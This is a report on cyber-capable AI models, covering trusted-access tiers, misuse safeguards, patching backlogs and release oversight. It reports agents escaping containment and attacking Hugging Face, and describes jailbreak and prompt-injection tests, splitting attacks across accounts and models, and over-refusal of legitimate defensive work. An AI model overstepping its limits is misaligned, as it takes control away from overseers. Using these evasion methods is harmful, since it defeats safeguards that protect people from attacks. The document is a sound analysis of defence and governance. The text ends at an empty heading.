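OpenAI's vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, now runs under the Daybreak name and has two tiers. Blue is for everyday defence, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to incidents. Red is for authorised attacks, such as breaking into a client's network to show its weaknesses. The table is based on OpenAI's current published rules.

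| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Any customer | Approved individuals, organisations and governments | Approved organisations, and a few individuals as exceptions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
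| GPT-6.2 Astra | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access with a separate approval |

Astra completed 92% of proof-of-concept exploit tasks with Blue, compared with 2.4% without it. OpenAI found a similar jump in red-team tasks, from 7.4% to 76.9%. With Blue, Astra also completed every task that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws. The underlying model was the same, so nearly all of the difference came from the safeguards.

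Most Blue users can't currently get that version of Astra. In September OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced cyber functions through Blue, but under the current rules Astra refuses Blue users less often only if their organisation also has Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red access. This caution makes sense because the exploit-building scores OpenAI published when it rated Astra Critical show what the model can do with Blue access.

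Even with Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a set of more advanced requests, which included chaining exploits, bypassing logins and gaining administrator rights. Most of this limit seems to come from the model's own training. When OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same kind of request, removing the system-level guardrails through Blue raised the completion rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only through Red, completed 95%.

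In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a tool that gets past the password store on a Mac and decrypts browser cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the request even with Blue, and GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to it. A security team might want such a tool to show a client what an intruder could steal, but a thief could ask for it in the same words. Preventing misuse of this kind of help therefore depends mostly on whom OpenAI admits to Red.

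When the programme began in February, OpenAI prohibited even trusted users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and running destructive or unauthorised tests. The more permissive the model, the more these rules depend on users' honesty and on OpenAI noticing violations.

### How users gain and lose access

An individual who wants Blue must be an adult with a paid plan. OpenAI also requires at least one physical security key, a small device needed to sign in. Passwords and codes sent by text message no longer work for signing in to the account. The applicant then goes through an identity check and a review, and may still be refused after completing every step.

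An organisation's administrator submits its application. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security expertise and planned work. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and how much the applicant could improve others' security. Red requires stronger verification. Organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber through the API must also send their requests from approved network addresses.

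After approval, an organisation still has to enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects, and on the newer models a user must also select it for each request, so ordinary work keeps the ordinary safeguards. Customers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to their own customers. Approved partners are an exception and can bring the models into security products and managed services, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

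These checks identify only the user, and OpenAI makes the customer responsible for establishing whose computer the agent is about to attack. OpenAI could ask for the owner's written permission before each test, as a careful security company does, but this would slow down urgent work and forgeries might be hard to spot.

Users can lose access without doing anything suspicious. According to OpenAI, an individual who turns off the required account security or removes the last qualifying key can lose approval, and must then verify their identity and apply again. If OpenAI detects abuse, it can tighten the user's limits or move them to a lower tier. TechInformed reports that it can also make the user sign in again or remove access completely.

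The vetting has failed at least once. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed Blue access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to reapply. Presumably the fault had let some people through without a proper check. OpenAI's notice does not say how many accounts were affected or what their owners had done with the access. Unlike a reviewer's mistake on a single application, a fault in an automated process can let in many people before anyone notices. OpenAI wants to automate more of these decisions, so this risk will probably grow.

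### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic also vets users through the three access levels it opened in October. Its scanning product, Claude Security, depends less on the customer's honesty, because customers can't instruct Mythos 5 directly. Someone who gets a Claude Security account by fraud therefore can't use prompts to get around the model's refusals.

Google DeepMind's provision for trusted testers is about when the company must assess its models, and does not create a programme with published tiers that defenders could apply to join.

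### The layers that ordinary users face

Anyone can open an ordinary account, so OpenAI relies on safeguards instead of vetting for most customers. The first safeguard is the model's refusals. An agent can do harm through its actions as well as its answers, so OpenAI also trains its models in simulated working environments, some based on real customer sessions involving security. This training teaches the model to avoid harmful steps during a task, including steps the user never mentioned.

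The second layer consists of classifiers that check the model's work. Besides the fast classifier and the slower reasoning model that read conversations, OpenAI uses classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text and a separate check determines whether to block it. For users without trusted access, this layer also blocks some work the model might otherwise have done, such as searching for flaws on a large scale or building chains of exploits.

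Account enforcement is the third layer. It is based on what a user has done over time, because a single request may look harmless. Repeated attempts to chain exploits, for example, can lead to an automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account.

OpenAI can also switch a suspicious account to a stricter setting, in which Astra refuses most of the dual-use work it would normally do. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

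### What the jailbreak test measured

OpenAI tested the first layer by itself, with the classifiers off. It used a fixed set of prompts that other AI models had written to get past the refusals of earlier GPT models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4%, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

The improvement is real but probably smaller than those figures suggest. The prompts were designed to beat earlier models, which lowers Sol's score. OpenAI had also trained Astra against some of the same attacking models. To check that Astra had learned something more general, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model not used in training, but it published only the combined score for both halves.

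Cyber was also Astra's weakest category. Astra refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of the prompts about violence and biological threats. One likely reason it did worse on cyber is that legitimate security work closely resembles an attack. A model that refused nearly everything about exploits would be useless to defenders, while few people would be inconvenienced if it refused nearly everything about making a pathogen more dangerous.

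### Why one refusal rate is not enough

A criminal can try more than once. If someone sends Astra ten prompts like those in the test, and it has an independent 91.5% chance of refusing each one, the chance that it refuses all ten is 0.915<sup>10</sup>, or about 41%. The chance that it fails to refuse at least one is therefore about 59%, or between 44% and 71% across the confidence interval for the refusal rate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same chance would be over 99%.

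Real attempts are not independent, which can lower or raise the attacker's chance of success. If the attacker sends ten versions of one idea, Astra may well refuse them all for the same reason. In the extreme case, 8.5% of ideas always work and the rest never do, so repeating one idea ten times leaves the chance of success at 8.5%. But an attacker who learns from each refusal and changes approach could do better than 59%. Once something works, the attacker can also reuse and share it until OpenAI finds and fixes the weakness.

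OpenAI ran a second test that comes closer to this situation. The attacking model could read Astra's answers and adjust its approach over several turns, and Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models, and the attackers were quite different from those OpenAI had used in training. This test also left out the classifiers.

Further layers of safeguards greatly reduce an attacker's chances if they fail on different prompts than the model does. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifiers catch 90% of the harmful answers that get past Astra's refusals. The chance of success per attempt then falls from 8.5% to 0.85%, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts falls from 59% to about 8%. The classifiers add nothing if they miss the same prompts that Astra fails to refuse. OpenAI tries to avoid this in biology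 by training the model's refusals separately from the other safeguards.

Account enforcement differs because each failed attempt gives the provider more evidence of misuse. An attacker who needs fifty tries may be moved to a stricter model or lose the account by the twentieth. The calculation for ten attempts doesn't include this effect. It also counts a single harmful answer as a success, although an intruder usually needs many answers that work together.

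### Attacks on the whole system

OpenAI also attacked the model and its safeguards together. One part of its automated red-teaming used computing equivalent to an estimated 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 23 years on a single chip. The estimate covers only the computing used by the model under attack, so the full effort used more.

Neither the jailbreaks OpenAI already knew about nor systematic variations on them produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. OpenAI did find new jailbreaks, but in searches where the attackers could see Astra's reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies, so an outsider would have a harder time. The number of GPU-hours OpenAI used per new jailbreak would give a rough idea of how hard one is to find, but the total reflects only how much OpenAI searched.

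The four outside companies found no qualifying jailbreaks, but that result depends partly on what OpenAI counted. A jailbreak had to unlock help that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then assessed how much the jailbreak damaged the model's abilities. Assessing the damage is reasonable because a jailbreak that leaves the model unable to write a working exploit is of little use to an attacker. However, the result doesn't rule out smaller failures that could help with one step of an attack.

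Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 is a reason not to rely too heavily on such a result, because AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak that Anthropic's paid testers did not find. AISI's published work in Astra's system card covers the agent's own behaviour, so it does not provide a similar check on Astra's misuse safeguards.

OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. It aims to make them difficult to find and to fix them quickly, and it has a team that responds to new reports at any hour. This can work against criminals who share a method widely, since OpenAI has a good chance of seeing it, but a well-funded group that keeps its method secret and uses it rarely is much harder to stop.

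### Trusted accounts in the wrong hands

Stealing an approved defender's account may be easier than defeating the safeguards. OpenAI's security keys protect well against ordinary password theft, because a criminal can't copy the key's secret or trick the owner into reading it out. They do less against malicious software on a computer where the owner has already signed in. OpenAI requires the keys only for people who join as individuals. Organisations, which can get the most permissive models, follow a separate process.

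An approved employee can also misuse an account. A company can limit this risk by enabling Daybreak for only a few people, but identity checks and security keys would not stop someone with a legitimate account and bad intentions. OpenAI would have to recognise the misuse from the work itself, and an unauthorised attack may look the same as an authorised one.

A criminal may not need an account to misuse an agent. Defenders use agents to examine malware and suspicious messages, and attackers can hide instructions in these that the agent may follow, a technique called prompt injection. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against such attacks, estimated that with 15 attempts per scenario, an attacker would succeed against Astra in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a defender's agent may read thousands of hostile files, so attackers may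 still have many chances to succeed.

OpenAI has described its enforcement process but not how many accounts it has banned or how many of those belonged to approved defenders. Even a low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that misuse is rare or that OpenAI seldom detects it. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't show whether vetting and safeguards prevent misuse either, since no customer was involved and the production safeguards were off. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards it had at the time would have prevented that attack. This is some evidence that they can stop a misbehaving agent, but not that they can stop a person who is trying to get around them.

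### Harmful work in harmless pieces

A criminal can ask for an attack one innocent-looking step at a time. Administrators routinely map networks, interpret error messages and write scripts to copy files, so a classifier that checks each conversation separately may not flag requests for help with these tasks.

OpenAI's main response is to monitor more of a user's activity together when it considers the account high risk. This helps once an account has attracted suspicion, but a careful attacker will try to avoid that. Attackers are harder to detect if they spread the work over several accounts, and harder still if they give half the steps to another company's model, because OpenAI never sees those steps.

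An attacker who splits up an attack still has to know which steps are needed and how to fit the results together, so this method is least useful to the beginners whom a capable agent would help most. That protection may not last, because a freely downloadable model with no safeguards could plan the attack and divide it into harmless requests. The attacker would then need the stronger model only for the difficult parts. Developers could watch for this by sharing information about suspicious accounts. OpenAI's April plan proposes a real-time hub where AI companies and governments could exchange warnings.

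### Defenders who are refused

Strict safeguards also block people with good reasons to ask. In August Axios reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI chose its exploit tasks to check whether safeguards hinder useful defensive work. With the ordinary safeguards, Astra completed hardly any of them, and fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed 5%. Astra is less likely than Sol to refuse harmless requests in general, so security seems to be an exception.

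Anthropic's figure for Fable 5, whose classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, sounds much better, but it covers all sessions, and most of them probably had nothing to do with security. If one session in fifty involved security work, the classifiers could block every one of those and still trigger in only 2% of sessions. The share of legitimate security requests that the safeguards block would be more useful, but to calculate it a developer has to decide which requests were legitimate, the same judgement that is difficult for the classifiers.

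The interruptions can also affect people who do not work in security. OpenAI warned before Astra's launch that its checks might stop work that seems unrelated to security, or long-running agent tasks.

Trusted access is supposed to spare defenders from refusals, but approved users can still encounter them. The model may decline an ambiguous request, or the system may block it, slow it down or send it to a different model. OpenAI asks users to report clearly defensive requests that it has blocked by mistake. These reports help with later requests, but not with an attack in progress.

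Vetting also takes time that the victim of an attack may not have. An individual who applies only after finding an intruder has to set up security keys, prove their identity and wait for a review. A user who has lost every way of signing in except a recovery key must wait 48 hours to get back into the account. Defenders can avoid much of this delay by getting approval and testing their access before they need it. Hugging Face's advice to keep a capable open model ready still makes sense for those who can't get approval, and as a backup for those who can.

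## Whether restricted release gives defenders a head start

Restricted release is meant to let defenders make software safer before attackers have comparable models. This requires defenders to find and report flaws, maintainers to write fixes, and users to install them. In 2026, defenders were very successful at finding flaws, but maintainers and users were much slower to write and install fixes. An openly available model with similar abilities arrived within about five months.

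### What Project Glasswing found

The best-documented attempt to give defenders a head start is Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations used Claude Mythos Preview on their own systems and on open-source software. Anthropic asked them to share what they learned where they could, and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that the project later expanded to more than 15 countries.

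By May 22, most of the original partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. One flaw it found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an exploit that would let an attacker forge security certificates and run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have since patched the flaw.

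Most of the flaws the models reported appear to be real. Anthropic's public dashboard of its open-source findings listed 37,966 candidate flaws by November 2 (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed only about a sixth of them (6,376) and confirmed 94.2% of those. The confirmed flaws include some that others had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix.

The models also tend to overstate how serious a flaw is. Reviewers agreed with the rating for 62.4% of 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical by May. Defenders with early access still had a far larger number of serious flaws to work on than they would otherwise have had.

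### From report to patch

Anthropic's May counts for open-source software come from its own update and from a mailing-list post from the same day, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which quotes the dashboard.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
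| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number still unpatched tripled. Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month over that period and received reports of about 650 new ones. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are wrong and Anthropic doesn't learn of every patch.

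The overall rate is low partly because many of the reports are recent. The reports that maintainers already had in May are a fairer test. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, only 39% of the flaws would have had a patch more than five months later. Most of those early reports were sent unchecked, at the maintainers' request, so some of the remaining 61% may not have needed a patch.

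In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include patched flaws, and maintainers had by then patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. It left out the other 455, including any that would take much longer to patch.

### The dispute over the numbers

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, gives the harshest assessment so far in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger that accompanies Anthropic's dashboard, only 15 more than in September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers.

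The figures 217 and 629 differ because they count fixes in different ways. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that maintainers have released patches for 629 flaws, whether or not they answered the report, but only 217 of those are marked "fixed" in the ledger. On the narrower count, maintainers have fixed about 4% of the flaws Anthropic reported, compared with 12% on the broader one. The broader count better measures how much safer the software is, but it is still low.

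VulnCheck also makes the project look worse than it is by comparing the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings. Most of those findings are candidates that nobody has checked or reported, so no maintainer could have fixed them. The company also misreads a jump in duplicates, from 2 to 1,670 in two months, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump shows that Anthropic had been sending maintainers some flaws more than once.

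Poireault asked Anthropic for comment but had received no reply when the article appeared on November 11. On its dashboard, Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws. It has confirmed many that it has not yet had the capacity to report. It also calls patches a lagging measure because they take a long time to write.

KIberblick points out that the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and patch quietly. These fixes may be the project's largest benefit. Outsiders can measure only the fixes to open-source software, which depend heavily on volunteers.

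### Why some patches come faster

A company that scans its own code can have its own engineers fix the flaws it finds. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, businesses used it with a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to the fact that these businesses were fixing their own code.

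Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and that the company credited language models for the volume. Microsoft is a Glasswing partner, but it also has access to other models, so the figure shows what a rich company can do with AI in general, not how much early access to Mythos added.

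Open-source maintainers have no such staff. By May, several had told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. In October, Anthropic opened a free scanning service that sends findings directly to maintainers who ask for them. This removes the delay for outside review, but maintainers have to check the findings themselves.

Curl's maintainers received 45 reports from Anthropic this way. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, went through 34 and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor, with nine still to assess. Since October 26 the maintainers have accepted reports of minor and medium flaws only in public, because so many arrive. That saves them work, but attackers can read those reports too.

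Careful checking before a report seems to help. KIberblick's small scanning project confirms every finding and attaches a reproducible demonstration. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample is small and self-reported, and a project of this size can choose easy flaws. Still, the result suggests that Anthropic could get more software fixed by sending fewer and better reports.

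### From patch to protected user

A patch protects people only after they install it, and Anthropic does not track whether they do. The wolfSSL patch, for example, protects a router or camera only after the manufacturer includes it in an update and the owner installs that update. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to the ratings company Moody's.

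Publishing a fix can also help attackers. Open-source projects often put corrected code online before they ship it to users, and anyone can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether an AI model could do this for Firefox, using GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

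GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. An attacker could read files on a user's computer and steal saved passwords just by getting the user to load a web page. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per release.

Mozilla, which is among the best-equipped maintainers of open-source software, had used Mythos Preview to fix hundreds of flaws. Each fix could also have helped attackers find the flaw it corrected. For a few weeks, a flaw with a public fix that users haven't received may be more dangerous than one nobody knows about. Defenders who find ten times as many flaws therefore also need to ship updates faster, or attackers will have more flaws to exploit before users get the fixes.

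Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November, with the exploited share steady at about 1.4%. If that share holds, attackers will exploit about 1,400 of them, and the number that defenders urgently need to patch will have more than doubled, along with the total.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 2 of 442 published flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, compared with about six expected at the general rate. Garrity takes this as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers. But a successful head start would produce the same result, because defenders would have fixed the flaws first. Many of the 442 are also recent, so attackers have had less time to use them.

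### How long the lead lasts

Most estimates of the head start measure how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in cyber ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of a closed model released four months earlier.

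In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. The leading open-weight model by then was GLM-5.3, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had considered the model risky enough to delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested its safeguards and gave selected security partners access.

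Anthropic treats GLM-5.3 as the end of the lead that Mythos Preview gave defenders. In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. By this account, the lead lasted just under five months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview on April 7 to the end of August, though some partners had the model a few weeks before the announcement.

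Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in stressing the danger of its model. Epoch AI's estimate may imply a somewhat longer lead. If its six to seven months are counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matched closed models from about January or February, before Mythos Preview. The lead on general abilities may be shorter than either figure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind in early December, but did not measure cyber skills separately.

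A lead of five to seven months is about as long as an ordinary repair takes. Under Anthropic's current policy, maintainers get 90 days to fix a flaw before its details become public. If they use all 90 days and organisations then need three months to install the update, the repair takes about six months, plus the time needed to find, check and report the flaw.

Attackers may not need an equally good model to find the same flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that people are increasingly rediscovering flaws that others have already found, so the company no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months. From January 2027 it will give maintainers 30 days to fix serious flaws and 45 days to fix others, with exceptions where a fix takes longer, as with critical infrastructure. It accepts that the shorter deadlines may put more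 pressure on maintainers, and plans to include a suggested patch with its reports where it can.

Restriction can help defenders, since five months was enough for Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws and for large companies to change how they patch. Commentators who conclude that it is pointless go too far. A column in Lawfare, for example, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should put their effort into securing systems. Each stronger closed model also gives defenders a new head start, but they begin it with the flaws they didn't fix during the last one, and in open-source software that backlog is growing.

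The main obstacle to patching therefore depends on who makes the software. For open-source projects run by volunteers, it is writing and reviewing the fix. Large companies can now produce fixes in great numbers, so their main obstacle is probably getting customers to install them.

### Attacks since September

AI-assisted attacks rose sharply soon after GLM-5.3 became available. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

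The British agency found that attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. Vetting cannot stop anyone from downloading an open model. The resold access probably came mostly from ordinary accounts, which far outnumber approved defenders' accounts, though resellers might also obtain some of those.

This evidence can support either side. The attackers may have used weaker models because restriction kept the strongest ones from them, or because weaker models were all they needed. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them, which favours the second explanation. A head start in finding obscure zero-days does little against attacks that succeed because someone has not installed an available update.

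The timing doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 caused the rise, since cheaper and older open models could have done much of the same work. Defenders were also under strain for other reasons. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaw disclosures known as "Black October" and cites a report that emergency responders were struggling to keep up. Lambert interprets the strain as a sign that more people are patching the internet.

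### Defenders outside the programmes

Hugging Face's response to the July break-in is the best example of an open model helping a defender who could not rely on closed ones. When safeguards on commercial models blocked its investigation, the company used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026), it had already stopped the intrusion and begun reconstructing it with open models when OpenAI's staff contacted it. OpenAI invited the company into a private programme only after that.

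GLM-5.2 had come out only a month earlier and, by CAISI's measure, was about four months behind the best closed models. It was still good enough for Hugging Face, which urgently needed a model that would answer, even if it wasn't the most capable.

So although the spread of open models ends the approved defenders' lead, it also equips defenders who never had early access. But Hugging Face is an AI company with its own computers and a security team that knew how to run a large model. Few hospitals, school districts or water utilities could have done the same. TechInformed notes that such organisations often lack the capacity to run advanced cyber models themselves, so approving them for access would not be enough. Many would benefit more from a service that installs their updates and monitors their networks.

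Volunteer maintainers are also left out, because they get the findings but lack the staff to deal with them. Besides the free scans, Anthropic now offers eligible maintainers six months of its Claude Ultra plan at no cost. A model can draft a patch, but someone who knows the project still has to decide whether it is right. For many projects, paying for a few months of that person's time would probably help more than another thousand findings.

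## Who should approve the move to the next stage

The developer still almost always decides whether a cyber-capable agent moves to the next stage. It defines the threshold, runs most of the tests, judges its own safeguards and sets the release date. In August, OpenAI decided by itself that Astra might be Critical and chose which work to pause. It promised to let government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model, but did not need their approval to launch.

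### Why developers decide, and the objections

The developer knows the most about its model because it has the training records, every intermediate version and, in Astra's case, tens of thousands of past tasks from its employees to test against. Outsiders may get a few weeks to test a version that differs from the final one, as in some early tests of Mythos Preview.

Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI published its August finding the day after reaching it. If defenders' lead over attackers lasts five to seven months, a 90-day outside review would use up about half of it.

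The best evidence of a model's ability is often a working attack on software that nobody has patched yet, and each extra reviewer could leak it. That is a reason to limit who sees the evidence, but a few outsiders with security clearances could still review it.

The main objection to letting a company approve its own model for the next stage is that the company profits from selling it. Forlini reported that OpenAI considers sales of defensive cybersecurity vital to its income and has made them a top priority for its head of revenue. OpenAI was therefore relying on income from the same functions whose safety it had to judge.

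Companies sometimes delay a release voluntarily despite commercial pressure, but they also decide when they have waited long enough. OpenAI held Astra back for several weeks after the Hugging Face attack. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on November 30 Anthropic postponed its next model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic also called for federal pauses in AI training, which fits its view that one careful company achieves little by stopping alone.

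Outsiders also see too little of the evidence to check these decisions. OpenAI has not published the passing mark for Astra's alignment tests or the internal report behind the release. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI disclosed at most about a third of them.

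### What outside testers can do

AISI tests some models before release, sometimes with the cyber safeguards off. It works by agreement with developers and cannot order them to delay a release. Its findings have not visibly stopped one. Anthropic launched Fable 5, and OpenAI launched Astra, despite worrying results from AISI's early tests. AISI published its full report on Astra 25 days after the launch.

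The US government's testing centre, now called CAISI, also depends on agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after release. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that by June 2026 OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for federal review, but the White House was still urging Meta to join.

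METR needs an invitation from the developer, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report on the July attack. Private testers such as Irregular work for the developers whose models they test, so a tester that often delayed launches would risk losing customers.

The clearest cases of an outsider holding back a model involve the US government. The June order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline was an export control, and it soon worked much like a licence. CNN's *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model* (2026) reports that officials revised the licence requirements so that Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 to selected organisations. ChinaTechNews' *US Allows Release of Anthropic's AI Model Amid National Security Concerns* (2026) says there were more than 100 of them. It also reports that OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's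 request and gave the authorities information about the vetted partners who could use it in the meantime.

The US government can therefore stop a release when it wants to, but it issued the June order about two months before it finished its framework for testing such models. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate. There was no agreed federal standard for judging that complaint.

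### What the law requires

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law that requires developers to get permission before releasing a cyber-capable model. Most of their rules require documents before release and reports after an incident.

| | Before release | After an incident | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Risk assessment, usually with outside evaluators, and a report to the EU's AI Office | First report within 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, or 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In force; the European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
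| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework and a public report on each new model | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework | Report within 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | No reporting duty for developers | In effect |

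Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. Its chapter on safety and security lists cyber offence and loss of control among the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. The Commission can test a model already on the European market, order the company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. These powers are stronger than AISI's or CAISI's, but they mostly apply once a model is on the market. It is unclear how far they would apply to an attack by an unreleased model in an American laboratory.

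California's law requires developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report it under this law.

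SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published framework. The fines make a company's voluntary promises legally binding, but they give the company a reason to promise less.

New York's legislature originally voted to forbid releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law omits this rule, which would have come closest to an external gate.

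The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs agencies to develop a classified test of cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers give the government access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The access period was originally 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

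The order states only that its section on AI models does not authorise mandatory licensing. Tech Policy Press, which covers technology regulation, says the order explicitly rules out an "FDA for AI", as some officials had described the plan, after the agency that approves medicines. The order does not restrict the government's other powers, and ten days later the government used export controls against Anthropic.

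The review comes at a useful time, before restricted live access begins. But the order calls for the agencies to measure only what a model can do, not whether an agent stays within its scope. Outsiders can't tell whether the agencies added a test of the latter, because the framework they finished in August was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

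Congress may change this. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft from June that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. Democrats, who won back control of Congress in November, have stressed the need for regulation, according to Swenson.

### The lawsuits

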